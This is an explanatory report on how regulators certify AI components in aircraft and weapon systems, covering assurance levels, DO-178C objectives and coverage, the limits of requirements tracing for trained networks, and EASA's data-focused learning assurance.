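# Safety certification of AI components in aircraft and weapon systems

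## How aircraft and weapons are approved, and what kinds of AI are proposed for them

In safety certification, an authority examines evidence about an aircraft or one of its parts and decides whether it is safe enough for a stated use. Weapons go through a comparable review before armed forces may carry and fire them. Engineers designed these methods for hardware whose failure rates they could measure and software that people wrote line by line. Manufacturers now propose to add AI components, meaning parts whose behaviour comes at least partly from a trained model. A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which a computer tunes on example data until the outputs are good enough. Much of the difficulty in certifying such parts arises because nobody decides what any single parameter is for.

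The Swiss company Daedalean built one such part, a landing aid for small aircraft, and spent a year studying it with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. Its only external sensor is a forward-looking camera. One neural network, a trained model made of layers of simple computing units, finds the runway in the image, and a tracking program follows it from frame to frame. A second network estimates the runway's geometry from the cropped image. Ordinary software then converts that geometry into the aircraft's position relative to the runway, smooths the result, and calculates how far the aircraft is from the glide slope, the sloping path down to the touchdown point. The system also checks for images unlike those for which the performance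 guarantees hold.

A camera-based landing system is attractive because landing accounts for 41 percent of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes, according to figures that Balduzzi and colleagues cite, and because a camera keeps working when someone jams or fakes the satellite signals that other landing aids need. In March 2021 Daedalean tested its system in Florida on a Cessna 182, with FAA researchers present, for two flights and eighteen approaches. The system performed well, and the team could explain the failures it saw. Whether that is enough evidence depends on who has to approve the system and what happens when it is wrong.

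### Who approves what

A national or regional regulator, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU, approves civil aircraft. The regulator certifies a design, called an aircraft type, and the manufacturer must then build each aircraft to that design. According to *Aircraft Certification* (Sovero, 2026), the FAA oversees the design, production and airworthiness of all US civil aviation products; Part 21 of the federal regulations governs the procedure, and Part 25 contains the standards for large "transport category" aeroplanes. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, produces the evidence for the regulator to judge.

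The FAA and EASA give similar guidance on airborne software. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* follows the FAA's guidance as closely as EASA found practicable, and both are based on DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software. Most of this guidance is advisory and describes one acceptable way to satisfy the law. An applicant may propose another, which is important when an AI component does not fit the usual method.

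Military aircraft are mostly outside this system. Each armed service or defence ministry has its own airworthiness authority, such as Britain's Military Aviation Authority, which accepts an aircraft as fit to fly within approved limits. Separate boards review the safety of munitions. In the United States, the Navy has its Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board and the Air Force its Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board. These boards have traditionally focused on preventing weapons from exploding, launching or dropping when they should not. An uncrewed aircraft that carries missiles therefore needs at least two acceptances, one for the aircraft and one for the weapon, from people with different expertise. Neither process was originally designed to assess aircraft software that might propose targets.

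### Severity, probability and assurance level

A hazard is a condition that can lead to death, injury or damage. Its severity is how bad the worst credible outcome would be. Engineers find hazards through a functional hazard assessment, in which they list everything the system does and ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong, with and without a warning to the crew. Regulators call each answer a failure condition.

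The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for transport category aeroplanes, sorts failure conditions into five classes and gives four of them a range of acceptable probability, which is lower for more severe outcomes. Civil practice also assigns each class an assurance level, a letter that sets how much evidence the component needs. Electronic Design's *DO-178B* (2003) lists the level for each class, though its list predates the current software standard.

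| Severity | What the failure does | Acceptable average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people; crew too burdened to rely on | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
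| Minor | Slight loss of margin; crew actions well within their abilities | 10⁻³ or less (for reference; no calculation required) | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | None | E |

The figure 10⁻⁹ means one occurrence per billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours in total, so a failure condition exactly at this limit would be expected to occur about 0.09 times. That fits the FAA's description of such a condition as "not anticipated to occur" in the whole life of all aircraft of the type.

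According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems, as opposed to weather or crew error, were assumed to cause a tenth of accidents, or about four per ten million flight hours. Regulators set a goal of fewer than one per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, for all systems together. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill, and divided by 100 to get 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

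The limits for small aircraft were derived in the same way from different inputs. The FAA's 2011 circular *AC 23.1309-1E* starts from one fatal accident in 10,000 hours for light single-engine aeroplanes in poor visibility, attributes a tenth of those accidents to systems, and divides the result among ten potentially catastrophic conditions. This gives a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour for each condition, and the primary system is assigned assurance level C. For commuter aircraft, the highest class in the circular, the limit is 10⁻⁹ and the level is A. The 10⁻⁹ limit is therefore not universal, even within one country's civil rules, because each limit depends on how safe that class of aircraft already is and on some round-number assumptions.

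The last two columns of the table describe different things. Engineers can estimate how often physical parts break. Software does not wear out, but it contains mistakes, and for a complex function nobody can run every test that would find them. The FAA therefore accepts "development assurance" in place of exhaustive testing. This is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the code, and its rigour increases with the severity of the possible failure. Level A is the most demanding grade of this work, but it does not show that a program fails only once in a billion hours, which nobody measures.

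Meeting the numerical targets gives the FAA "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that a design complies. The design must also have no single failure that would be catastrophic, however unlikely the applicant calculates that failure to be. Failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent of one another, for instance because they share a cause, count together as a single failure.

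### One network, two severities

Balduzzi and colleagues considered two uses for the runway reader. It might advise a pilot, or it might guide an aircraft that lands itself.

For the advisory use, they considered several ways the system could fail. It may lose the ability to find runways, with or without alerting the crew, or it may stop giving guidance and alert them that it has. It may also mark something that is not a runway, or miss a runway in plain view. They rated each of these failures Minor because the pilot flies the landing by eye, with slightly more work. The ratings depend more on the pilot and the weather than on the network, since they all assume that the aircraft's manual restricts the system to daylight and good visibility.

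Wrong guidance without a warning is a harder case. The display shows a believable glide path that does not end at the runway. Balduzzi and colleagues singled out this condition for a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it. A pilot in daylight still has a good chance of noticing the error, though presumably less of one after coming to trust the display.

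Without a pilot, the same runway reader, with the same error rate, would have to meet stricter requirements. The study treats full autonomy only as an illustration outside its scope, but the FAA's definitions make the classification fairly clear. A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing is normally catastrophic, and unannounced wrong guidance close to the ground would prevent both if nobody aboard could correct it. On a large aeroplane, the runway reader would then need level A assurance and a failure probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. Failing to detect the runway, which is only a nuisance with a pilot aboard, would also become serious unless the aircraft could climb away and land by some other means.

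The rule on single failures also applies here, so a vision system with one camera could not be the only means of landing a large aeroplane, however accurate it was. Adding copies of the same network might not help, and the applicant would have to show that the copies would not all misread a scene in the same way.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a more recent study for the FAA by Paul, Prince and colleagues, examines a hypothetical system at level A, the most severe rating. The system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Networks estimate the aircraft's heading and its sideways distance from the runway centre line after touchdown, and the autopilot steers accordingly. The study covers one scenario in which a human can override the autopilot and one with no human at all. Level A for trained networks is so far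 only a research exercise, and the team assumed that rating to give its safety arguments a demanding test. Its previous case was level D, where a failure would have minor consequences.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier work in which conventional assurance proved compatible with machine learning up to level C for selected uses, such as recognising runway signs. They conclude that standard methods are insufficient above that level.

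The small-aircraft rules require only level C for a Cessna 182, a light single-engine aeroplane, even where a failure would be catastrophic. Daedalean's reader probably could not land one without a pilot on that basis, or at least not straightforwardly. The FAA derived the lenient figures from the accident record of aircraft with pilots, and it lists pilot training and workload among the factors that determine how well a small aeroplane copes with failures. Removing the pilot therefore removes part of the justification for the leniency. The circular also warns that aircraft with many complex systems and advanced technology may need lower failure probabilities and higher levels than their class suggests.

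### Three kinds of AI component

The runway reader is of the most familiar kind, a network that recognises or estimates something. A person or an ordinary program then decides what to do with its answer. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a similar landing aid in which the network only finds the runway. Conventional code tracks the corners and estimates the position. It also checks whether this is the expected runway and whether its corners make geometric sense, so it can reject a bad answer. Other proposed uses for this kind of network include spotting debris on runways and diagnosing equipment faults.

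An agent chooses actions over time to reach a goal. One way to produce an agent is reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and adjusts its parameters to increase that reward. Designers choose the reward, and the model learns its behaviour through training. There may be no list of correct actions against which to check the agent's actions. Each action also changes the situation the agent faces next, so a small error can grow over a manoeuvre.

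A language-model agent combines a model trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next with a program that lets the model use tools or issue commands in a loop. It might look up a procedure for a crew or draft a mission plan. Because its inputs and outputs can be nearly any text, it is hard to write down the conditions in which someone has shown it to work.

Some components are hard to assign to just one of these kinds. ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems meant to replace the one on today's airliners, issues instructions such as "climb" or "turn left", as an agent would. But its designers calculated the best instruction for each encounter beforehand and stored the results in a table. The table is too big for current aircraft computers, so researchers train a network to reproduce it in less memory, as Christensen and colleagues do with simplified versions. Engineers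 can compare the network with the table entry by entry, so it is much easier to assess than an agent that worked out its own behaviour.

Models also differ in whether they keep learning after approval. A frozen model's parameters do not change in service, so the model in use is the one that engineers tested. A model that learns in service keeps adjusting its parameters, so evidence gathered before approval describes an earlier version, and two aircraft that were identical when they left the factory may come to behave differently. Any of the three kinds can be frozen. Freezing a language-model agent fixes its behavior less than one might expect, because the model can still respond differently when its input text changes or when its program keeps notes from earlier tasks.

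Published work on certification mainly covers the kinds of AI that are easiest to certify. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) covers only image-type networks that developers train beforehand and do not retrain in operation. Paul and colleagues limit their arguments to networks trained on examples with known answers, and suggest only that other techniques might be able to use the same arguments. A regulator can therefore learn rather little about an AI pilot trained by reinforcement learning from a positive result for a fixed network that reads runway images.

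### What is flying or on test in late 2026

Regulators have already approved automation that can land an aircraft without a pilot and does not depend on a trained model. *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland For Epic E1000 AX Turboprop* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the FAA approved Garmin's Autoland for the Epic E1000 AX, a single-engine turboprop, on 30 September 2026. The approval activates the system on new aircraft and on those customers already have. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can press a button, and the system picks an airport, flies there and lands. Its failures could be as deadly as those of a runway-recognition model flying alone, but its behaviour comes from rules that engineers wrote and can trace back to requirements. The difficulty for certification comes from training, which a highly autonomous system may not use at all and a system that only gives advice may use heavily.

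Trained components are entering general aviation, which covers private and light aircraft, mostly as assistants. Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, counted more than a dozen companies developing products for cockpits of all kinds, and found some general-aviation products already on the market. Daedalean's PilotEye uses cameras to detect hazards and help pilots avoid collisions. Merlin Pilot, from a Boston company, would serve first as a virtual safety pilot, with autonomous flight as a later aim. PlaneDNA digitises and analyses maintenance records rather than helping to fly the aircraft. "AI in the cockpit" thus covers products whose failures differ enormously in severity, and Merlin Pilot's failures would become more severe as it moved to autonomous flight.

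Dassault Aviation (2026) announced that it had flown two AI algorithms on its Rafale fighter. Satam (2026) reports in *Dassault Tests Rafale with New AI Technologies for Crew Support* that they are meant to support the crew and could enter later upgrades. The Greek magazine ΠΤΗΣΗ adds in *Γαλλία — Δύο αλγόριθμοι τεχνητής νοημοσύνης πέταξαν με Rafale* (2026) that they do not yet have a contract, certification or an operational role. Permission for a test flight covers only that flight under controlled conditions, so it is much more limited than acceptance for service.

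Uncrewed combat aircraft have gone further towards the use of weapons. The YFQ-42A, which General Atomics builds for the US Air Force, is a "collaborative combat aircraft" (CCA), a semi-autonomous jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that it fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The shot is good evidence that the jet can release a missile, the kind of capability munitions boards have always examined, but not that a trained model could reliably pick out a real target.

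## Evidence required of ordinary flight software, and where a trained network does not fit

Most of the evidence for approving flight software comes from records of how developers wrote and checked the program, and only a small part comes from successful flights or missile shots. In civil aviation, two industry documents shape those records. ARP4754B, from the standards body SAE International, covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, and DO-178C covers the software inside them. (DO-254 does the same for electronic hardware.) Together they lead developers to link every piece of a program to a reason for having it, which nobody can do for most of the contents of a trained network.

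### From an aircraft function to a line of code

An invented example is a horn that sounds when an aircraft is about to land with its wheels up. The aircraft-level function is to alert the crew in time. Following ARP4754B, engineers assess how bad a failure of that function would be, decide which systems will perform the function, and write requirements for each system. One requirement might be that the warning computer sounds the horn whenever the landing gear is not locked down and either the aircraft is below 500 feet or the flaps are in their landing position.

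DO-178C applies from there on. The software team turns the system requirement into high-level software requirements, which describe what the program must do with its input signals. It then writes low-level requirements, detailed enough to code from directly. Testers write tests from the requirements and check whether the program behaves as required.

The team also records links from every system requirement forward to software requirements, code and tests, so a forgotten function shows up as a requirement with nothing linked to it. It also links every piece of code back to a requirement. At level A, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), code with no requirement behind it counts against the applicant even if it works correctly. This makes sense because nobody has considered what such code might do in flight. Some code comes from the programmers' own design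 decisions, such as how long to wait before trusting a flickering sensor. The team documents these decisions as "derived" requirements and passes them to the people assessing the system's safety.

Engineers still have to interpret this guidance. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) explains parts of ARP4754B that might otherwise be hard to put into practice, but its explanations are also only recommendations.

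The assurance level determines how many of DO-178C's objectives apply.

| Assurance level | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent checker | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Each condition shown to affect its decision, plus the level B and C measures |
| B | 69 | 18 | Each decision both true and false, plus the level C measure |
| C | 62 | 5 | Each statement at least once |
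| D | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

An independent checker is someone other than the author of the item. At level D, developers mainly have to show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements. The largest increase is from level D to level C, which adds 36 objectives, including those on low-level requirements and code coverage.

### What coverage measures

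Tests written only from the requirements may never run a branch of the program that no requirement mentions. To check for this, developers measure structural coverage. A tool records which parts of the code the tests run, and the developers investigate the rest. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written about the previous edition of the standard, explains why developers may not simply fill a gap with tests written from the code. Such tests would tend to treat the code as the definition of correct behaviour. The developers have to work out whether a requirement or a test is missing, or whether the code should be there.

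Level A calls for the strictest of these measures, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A condition is a single true-or-false item, and a decision is the whole expression built from conditions. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay fixed. For the horn, let A mean that the gear is not locked down, B that the aircraft is below 500 feet, and C that the flaps are in their landing position. The horn should sound when "A and (B or C)" is true. Four tests are enough:

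| Test | A | B | C | Horn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Sounds |
| 2 | False | True | False | Silent |
| 3 | True | False | False | Silent |
| 4 | True | False | True | Sounds |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the horn changes, so A has an effect of its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C.

A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ, or eight for the horn. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a survey of level A software from five airborne systems, in which two expressions had 36 conditions or more. At 100 tests per second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, whereas 37 tests would take less than half a second. NASA advises its engineers to rewrite requirements without compound conditions where they can.

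The four tests would catch many mistakes. If the programmer left out C, test 4 would fail, and if the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", test 2 would fail. But the tests would miss a misplaced bracket. The expression "(A and B) or C" gives the right answer in all four tests, which also achieve full MC/DC on it, but software using it would sound the horn on every normal landing with the flaps down. Replacing test 2 with one in which only C is true would expose the mistake. So even tests that achieve complete MC/DC can miss errors, and how many they miss depends on which tests the team chose.

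A coverage figure therefore measures how much of a planned activity the developers have completed, not the software's failure rate. Hayhurst and colleagues wrote that nobody had managed to define an objective test measure of software quality. A program with a misplaced bracket fails whenever it receives certain inputs and never otherwise, so its failure rate depends on how often flights produce those inputs, which developers cannot estimate for a mistake they have not found.

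From level B to level A, the limit on failure probability for a large aeroplane becomes a hundred times stricter, but DO-178C adds only two objectives: modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) and a check on machine code that does not correspond to anything in the source code. It would be hard to show that these, along with twelve more independent checks, make software a hundred times less likely to fail.

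The best argument for the method is its record. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on AI regulation, no recorded commercial crash has been due to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. This excludes crashes in which the software correctly implemented a bad requirement. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor, much as its designers had specified.

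### Where a trained network breaks the chain

Engineers can write top-level requirements for a network such as Daedalean's runway reader, because they can specify what a component must do, how accurately and in what conditions, without referring to what is inside it. They run into difficulty when they try to break those requirements down into more detailed ones.

Nobody knows how to write low-level requirements that define a runway in terms of pixels, which is largely why developers train a network instead. They supply labelled images, which become part of the specification. If the images include no wet runways at dusk, the gap will not appear in any written requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, describe the intended behaviour in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* as emerging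 from training rather than from "shall" statements.

Tracing backward from code to requirements also fails. An engineer can explain why the horn program compares altitude with 500, but can explain one of a network's millions of parameters only by saying that training left it at that value. In slides from 2023, Collins Aerospace called the tracing objectives irrelevant to networks because neither the parameters nor the code that uses them reflects a choice made to satisfy a particular requirement. Applied literally, the rule against code without a requirement would prohibit nearly everything that makes the network useful.

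A network passes coverage tests too easily. The code that runs it mostly multiplies inputs by parameters and adds up the results, with hardly any branches. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* cites an experiment in which one randomly picked input exercised all of the code. The same code could run a network that finds runways well, one that finds them badly, or one that finds cats, because only the parameters differ, and coverage would be 100 percent for all three.

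Choosing good tests is harder as well. Someone testing the horn program knows that its behaviour changes at 500 feet, and can try 499 and 501. A network also has such boundaries, but they result from training and no document lists them. A slight change in lighting or camera noise may push an image across a boundary and alter the output. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the network may behave slightly differently once developers move it from the powerful computers used for training to the less powerful ones on an aircraft.

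Randomness is usually less of a problem than people suggest. Zietsman attributes the breakdown to non-determinism in AI systems, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. That is often true of language models, whose programs may choose at random among likely words. A frozen image network ordinarily gives the same answer to the same image, and Bezzecchi and colleagues are right that its outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. It is still difficult to certify because a correct answer on one image guarantees little about a slightly different one.

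The industry made its own list of these problems in 2021. A joint committee on AI standards from SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, began by comparing existing standards with the way developers build trained models. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021) reviews standards for software, hardware and whole systems, both in aircraft and on the ground. EUROCAE published the same statement of concerns as *ER-022* (2021), which it announced as an analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used". Warwick, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, reported the conclusion that existing standards are inadequate for AI in safety-critical systems and that applicants will need new ways to show compliance.

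Besides the problems with requirements and tracing, the statement raises others that ordinary software hardly has. Developers must judge whether they have enough good training data. They must also connect a component with probabilistic performance to conventional systems that do not work that way. The committee was formed to write a new standard, so it was perhaps unlikely to conclude that none was needed. But according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, both the FAA and EASA have endorsed its concerns, and the disagreement is mostly about what to do next.

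### Attempts under the existing rules

*Toward Certification* argues that a network can already meet every applicable objective at level D. It first considers treating the network's parameters as a data file, since DO-178C allows configuration tables that change what a program does. Developers would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, which is practical for a small table but, according to the paper, impossible for a large network.

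The proposed solution is to train the network before the software process begins. The software team receives the finished network as a design and only has to code it faithfully, much as teams already write code from mathematical models of control systems. The network then counts as a set of low-level requirements. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage, so it doesn't require the team to check the links that the network breaks. The team still has to test the program against high-level requirements written in ordinary language.

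This seems a fair reading of the rules. Any level D program gets little internal scrutiny, because its failure would do little harm. But the argument doesn't provide a method for tracing a network or measuring coverage that developers could use at a higher level.

Collins Aerospace has been through a similar process with the FAA. Its network, rated level D, suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved an "issue paper", which sets out how an applicant may show compliance on a new question. This is an agreement about evidence, not approval of an aircraft with the network installed. The case was also fairly easy, since the network's answers can presumably be checked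 against the older algorithm's. Even for networks at this level, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* that DO-178C does not provide full coverage, and they propose partly automated checks on data, resilience and usability.

The missing objectives apply again at level C. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications*, proposed compensating for them through the design of the surrounding system. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, built an example system that recognises airport signs in camera images. It could alert the crew or brake automatically if the aircraft were about to cross a holding position without permission.

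Two networks process the images in parallel. Different people built them, using different network designs, different programming languages and training images from different flight simulators. A conventional program compares the answers and marks the output as invalid if the networks identify different types of sign or place the sign in clearly different parts of the image. The comparison should catch a mistake that only one network makes, so on this argument the whole system can reach level C with only level D assurance for each network.

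The team analysed 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. It met 14 directly and covered four by testing the network model in place of the final executable code. The other five include tracing the network to higher-level requirements and showing statement coverage. The team argued that the second network in its design makes up for these gaps without closing them.

How well it does so depends on how often both networks make the same mistake. Both receive images from one camera, so glare or dirt could mislead both. Both were trained on simulated scenes collected to meet the same list of conditions, and only 48 of the 552 images in one set showed snow. The test for agreement about position is also loose. Each network draws a box around the sign, and the area the boxes share must be at least 0.32 of the total area they cover. Two equal boxes can be out of line by half their width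 and still pass. The team chose 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95 percent of the time, which is a sensible aim but provides little evidence of how often the networks share errors.

Dmitriev and colleagues left a level A or B version, for taxiing without a pilot, to future work, and their approach does not extend easily to it. In usual practice, two independent components may each meet a level one below that of the function they jointly perform. A level B function would need two networks that each meet level C, but in their work a network contributes to level C only as half of a pair. The extra coverage measures at levels B and A would not help, because they are about as uninformative for a network as statement coverage.

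Regulators have set the same limit for now. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept only applications whose AI components are below level B. The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 also starts with levels C and D. ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, listed the standard for publication at the end of 2026.

### Whether new standards are necessary

One can reasonably argue for keeping the existing standards at the lower levels. Much of DO-178C applies to a network unchanged, including planning, version control, quality assurance and the check that the code matches the design. New standards also take years to agree on. The FAA broadly takes this position, using existing processes unless they are clearly inadequate and settling new questions project by project.

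Yet the more convincing examples all include work that DO-178C does not specifically require. Collins had to account for its training data. The runway-sign team labeled its images by condition so that reviewers could see which conditions were scarce. A developer who did none of this could still implement a badly trained network without error and reach full code coverage with one image. High-level tests might expose the problem, but only if someone had chosen them well. So if existing standards suffice "with care", most of the assurance comes from this additional work, and someone has to specify what it involves.

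The FAA sets out what it will accept from AI components in issue papers for individual products, while EASA does so in general guidance. Issue papers let a regulator learn from real products before it commits to general rules, but they make it harder for the next manufacturer to know what will be acceptable. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that companies may have to do the work twice to satisfy both authorities. The case for a new standard looks much stronger for software levels A and B than for lower levels, because nobody has yet found an adequate substitute for requirements tracing and structural coverage within the existing standard.

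It is less clear what a new standard should measure. DO-178C relies on evidence about development partly because nobody could measure the quality of software directly. Engineers can at least measure how often a network is wrong on examples kept out of training. The FAA has objected that the draft standard concentrates on the development process, and wants evidence about the finished network, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input. Such measurements would be better evidence than coverage figures, provided the test examples resemble the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

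## Evidence about data, training and conditions of use

A developer can account for the images, labels and training procedure that produced a network's parameters, and for the conditions the images should represent, although nobody can trace the parameters themselves to requirements. EASA calls this work learning assurance. The idea came from a joint study by EASA and Daedalean, which produced the first proposed guidelines of this kind, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. EASA has since developed it in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (Issue 2, March 2024).

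Engineers usually draw the development of a system as a V. On the way down they break requirements into a design, and on the way up they test each layer against its requirements. EASA turns the V into a W because a neural network needs two rounds of building and verification. In the first, developers gather data, train a model and verify it on their own computers. In the second, they convert the model into a program for the aircraft's computer and verify it again there. They don't always follow these steps in order, because after a poor test result they go back to collect more data or change the training. Conventional development assurance still applies to everything around the network, including the code that prepares its images and processes its answers.

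Suppose a company is developing a landing network. Like Daedalean's, it locates the runway in a camera image, but the company wants it to work in haze, rain and snow as well as in good weather.

### Defining the conditions

The company first defines the operational domain, the range of conditions in which it wants the system approved. For the landing system, these might be paved runways, in daylight or at dusk, with at least five kilometres' visibility. EASA also asks for an operational design domain, a more detailed description that covers the network and the code closest to it. This includes properties of the camera image, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration.

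| Parameter | Bands | Number of bands |
|---|---|---|
| Light | High sun, low sun ahead, overcast, dusk | 4 |
| Weather | Clear, haze, rain, snow | 4 |
| Runway type | Asphalt, concrete, patched or mixed | 3 |
| Camera angle to the runway centre line | From far left to far right | 5 |
| Distance to the runway | From two kilometres out to touchdown | 5 |

The limits may depend on one another. For instance, the company could accept haze only when the sun is high. It could also give the network a narrower domain than the whole system has, leaving out conditions in which the network performs badly. Occasionally the network's domain is wider, because training on images from just beyond a limit can improve performance near it.

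The evidence from this step is the list of parameters, ranges and dependencies, and a record that experts on both the aircraft and the network reviewed it. EASA expects applicants to take their parameters from industry standards, but the main standard is still a draft, so for now the reviewers have to rely largely on their own judgement.

The list can mislead because it contains only what somebody thought of. If nobody lists straight roads beside the runway, no later check against the domain will reveal that the images lack them. A company can also improve all its later results without improving the network, by removing difficult conditions from the domain. That is legitimate if something keeps the aircraft out of those conditions or detects that it has entered them, but otherwise the aircraft will still meet them.

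### Specifying, collecting and labelling the images

Next, the company writes requirements for its data, much as a conventional team writes requirements for code. EASA's list includes accuracy, resolution, origin, protection from corruption, relevance to the period of use, and separation between training and test sets. For the landing network, the company might require that labels mark each runway corner to within two pixels and that no image predates the last repainting of the runway. The evidence is the specification and, later, a record that the data meet it.

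Such a specification is weak evidence if the company wrote it to fit images it already had. EASA similarly warns that developers can justify almost any result if they see the data before picking a statistical test to compare it with the domain, so they should set the criteria for choosing a test first.

The images may come from flights, existing databases or simulators, and developers can make more by rotating, flipping or cropping existing ones. The evidence is a chain of records that traces each image in the final set back to its source and documents every change well enough for someone else to repeat it. These records replace part of the lost traceability, although they link the network to its data and do not explain its behaviour.

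A perfectly documented dataset can still cover operating conditions poorly. Ten altered copies of a picture taken in sunshine add no information about snow, and simulated snow includes only the effects that a programmer chose to model. EASA accepts simulated images as a complement to real ones, for instance for conditions at the edge of what the aircraft can safely fly, but prefers real images for the final test. Cleaning the data can also remove useful images. A technician may mistake glare for a camera fault and delete the only example of a low sun reflected from a wet runway.

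The labels give the correct answer for each image, and the company supports them with its labelling instructions and checks on samples. People may mark the runway corners by hand, or a program may calculate where the corners should appear from the aircraft's recorded position and the camera's angle. Automatic labelling is cheap and consistent, but it also repeats its mistakes. At two kilometres, an error of a tenth of a degree in the recorded camera angle shifts the runway's labelled position sideways by about 3.5 metres. If the same error affects every label, the network will learn the displaced position, which will count as correct in the test. Only an independent measurement, such as a survey of the camera's mounting, would reveal the error.

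### Counting the combinations

One method EASA suggests for checking whether the company has enough images is to divide the operational domain into boxes, one for each combination of bands, and count the images in each. EASA calls the boxes hypercubes because they have as many dimensions as there are parameters. The table above gives 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 5, or 1,200 boxes.

A camera that takes ten images a second during the last minute of an approach produces 600 images, so 100 approaches would produce 60,000, or an average of 50 per box. But light, weather and runway type, which together make 48 combinations, hardly change during one approach, so 100 approaches provide only about two per combination. If the company sets aside 20 approaches for testing, those can represent at most 20 combinations, leaving at least 28 untested. The 18 approaches that Daedalean flew in Florida would have covered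 even fewer, although its system had a much narrower domain, limited to daylight and good visibility.

The count does reveal some gaps. For example, if the data has no pictures of wet runways at dusk, every box that combines "rain" and "dusk" is empty. The company can then fly more approaches in the rain at dusk, add simulated images, or remove that combination from the domain. It can also mark some boxes as physically impossible and explain why.

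The number of empty boxes depends on how finely the company divides each parameter. With two bands per parameter there would be only 32 boxes, and probably none would be empty, even though the company had taken no new pictures. A full box may also contain 50 nearly identical images of one runway on one evening. The count therefore measures completed work, as code coverage does, but it is more informative than code coverage for a network because the boxes represent conditions that an aircraft will meet.

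EASA's guidance on these checks draws on MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), an EU-funded research project on evaluating data sets and trained models for aviation. According to EASA's summary of the project's interim results, developers have to assess completeness case by case, using several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert work and judgement. This is difficult in large part because nobody has reliable figures for how often many of the relevant conditions occur.

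MLEAP's methods examine the images themselves, which partly makes up for parameters that nobody listed. Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which the images differ most and plots each image as a dot on a chart with two or three axes. An empty area or a tight cluster suggests missing or repetitive data. Another method measures the entropy of each image, roughly how complicated it is, to find complex scenes that may need more examples. A third compares images across sets, which can show whether the test images resemble the training images. All of these results are leads for an expert to follow up. A chart with two axes can easily leave out the one difference that causes the network's errors, so an evenly filled chart does not prove that there is no such difference.

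Completeness can also conflict with another EASA requirement, that the data be representative, meaning that conditions appear in the right proportions. If rain at dusk occurs on one approach in 200, a random sample of 100 approaches has a 61 percent chance of containing none. Deliberately collecting 20 such approaches makes the data more complete but less representative. A company can meet both requirements by collecting extra examples of rare conditions and weighting the results by how often each condition occurs, but those frequencies are often missing.

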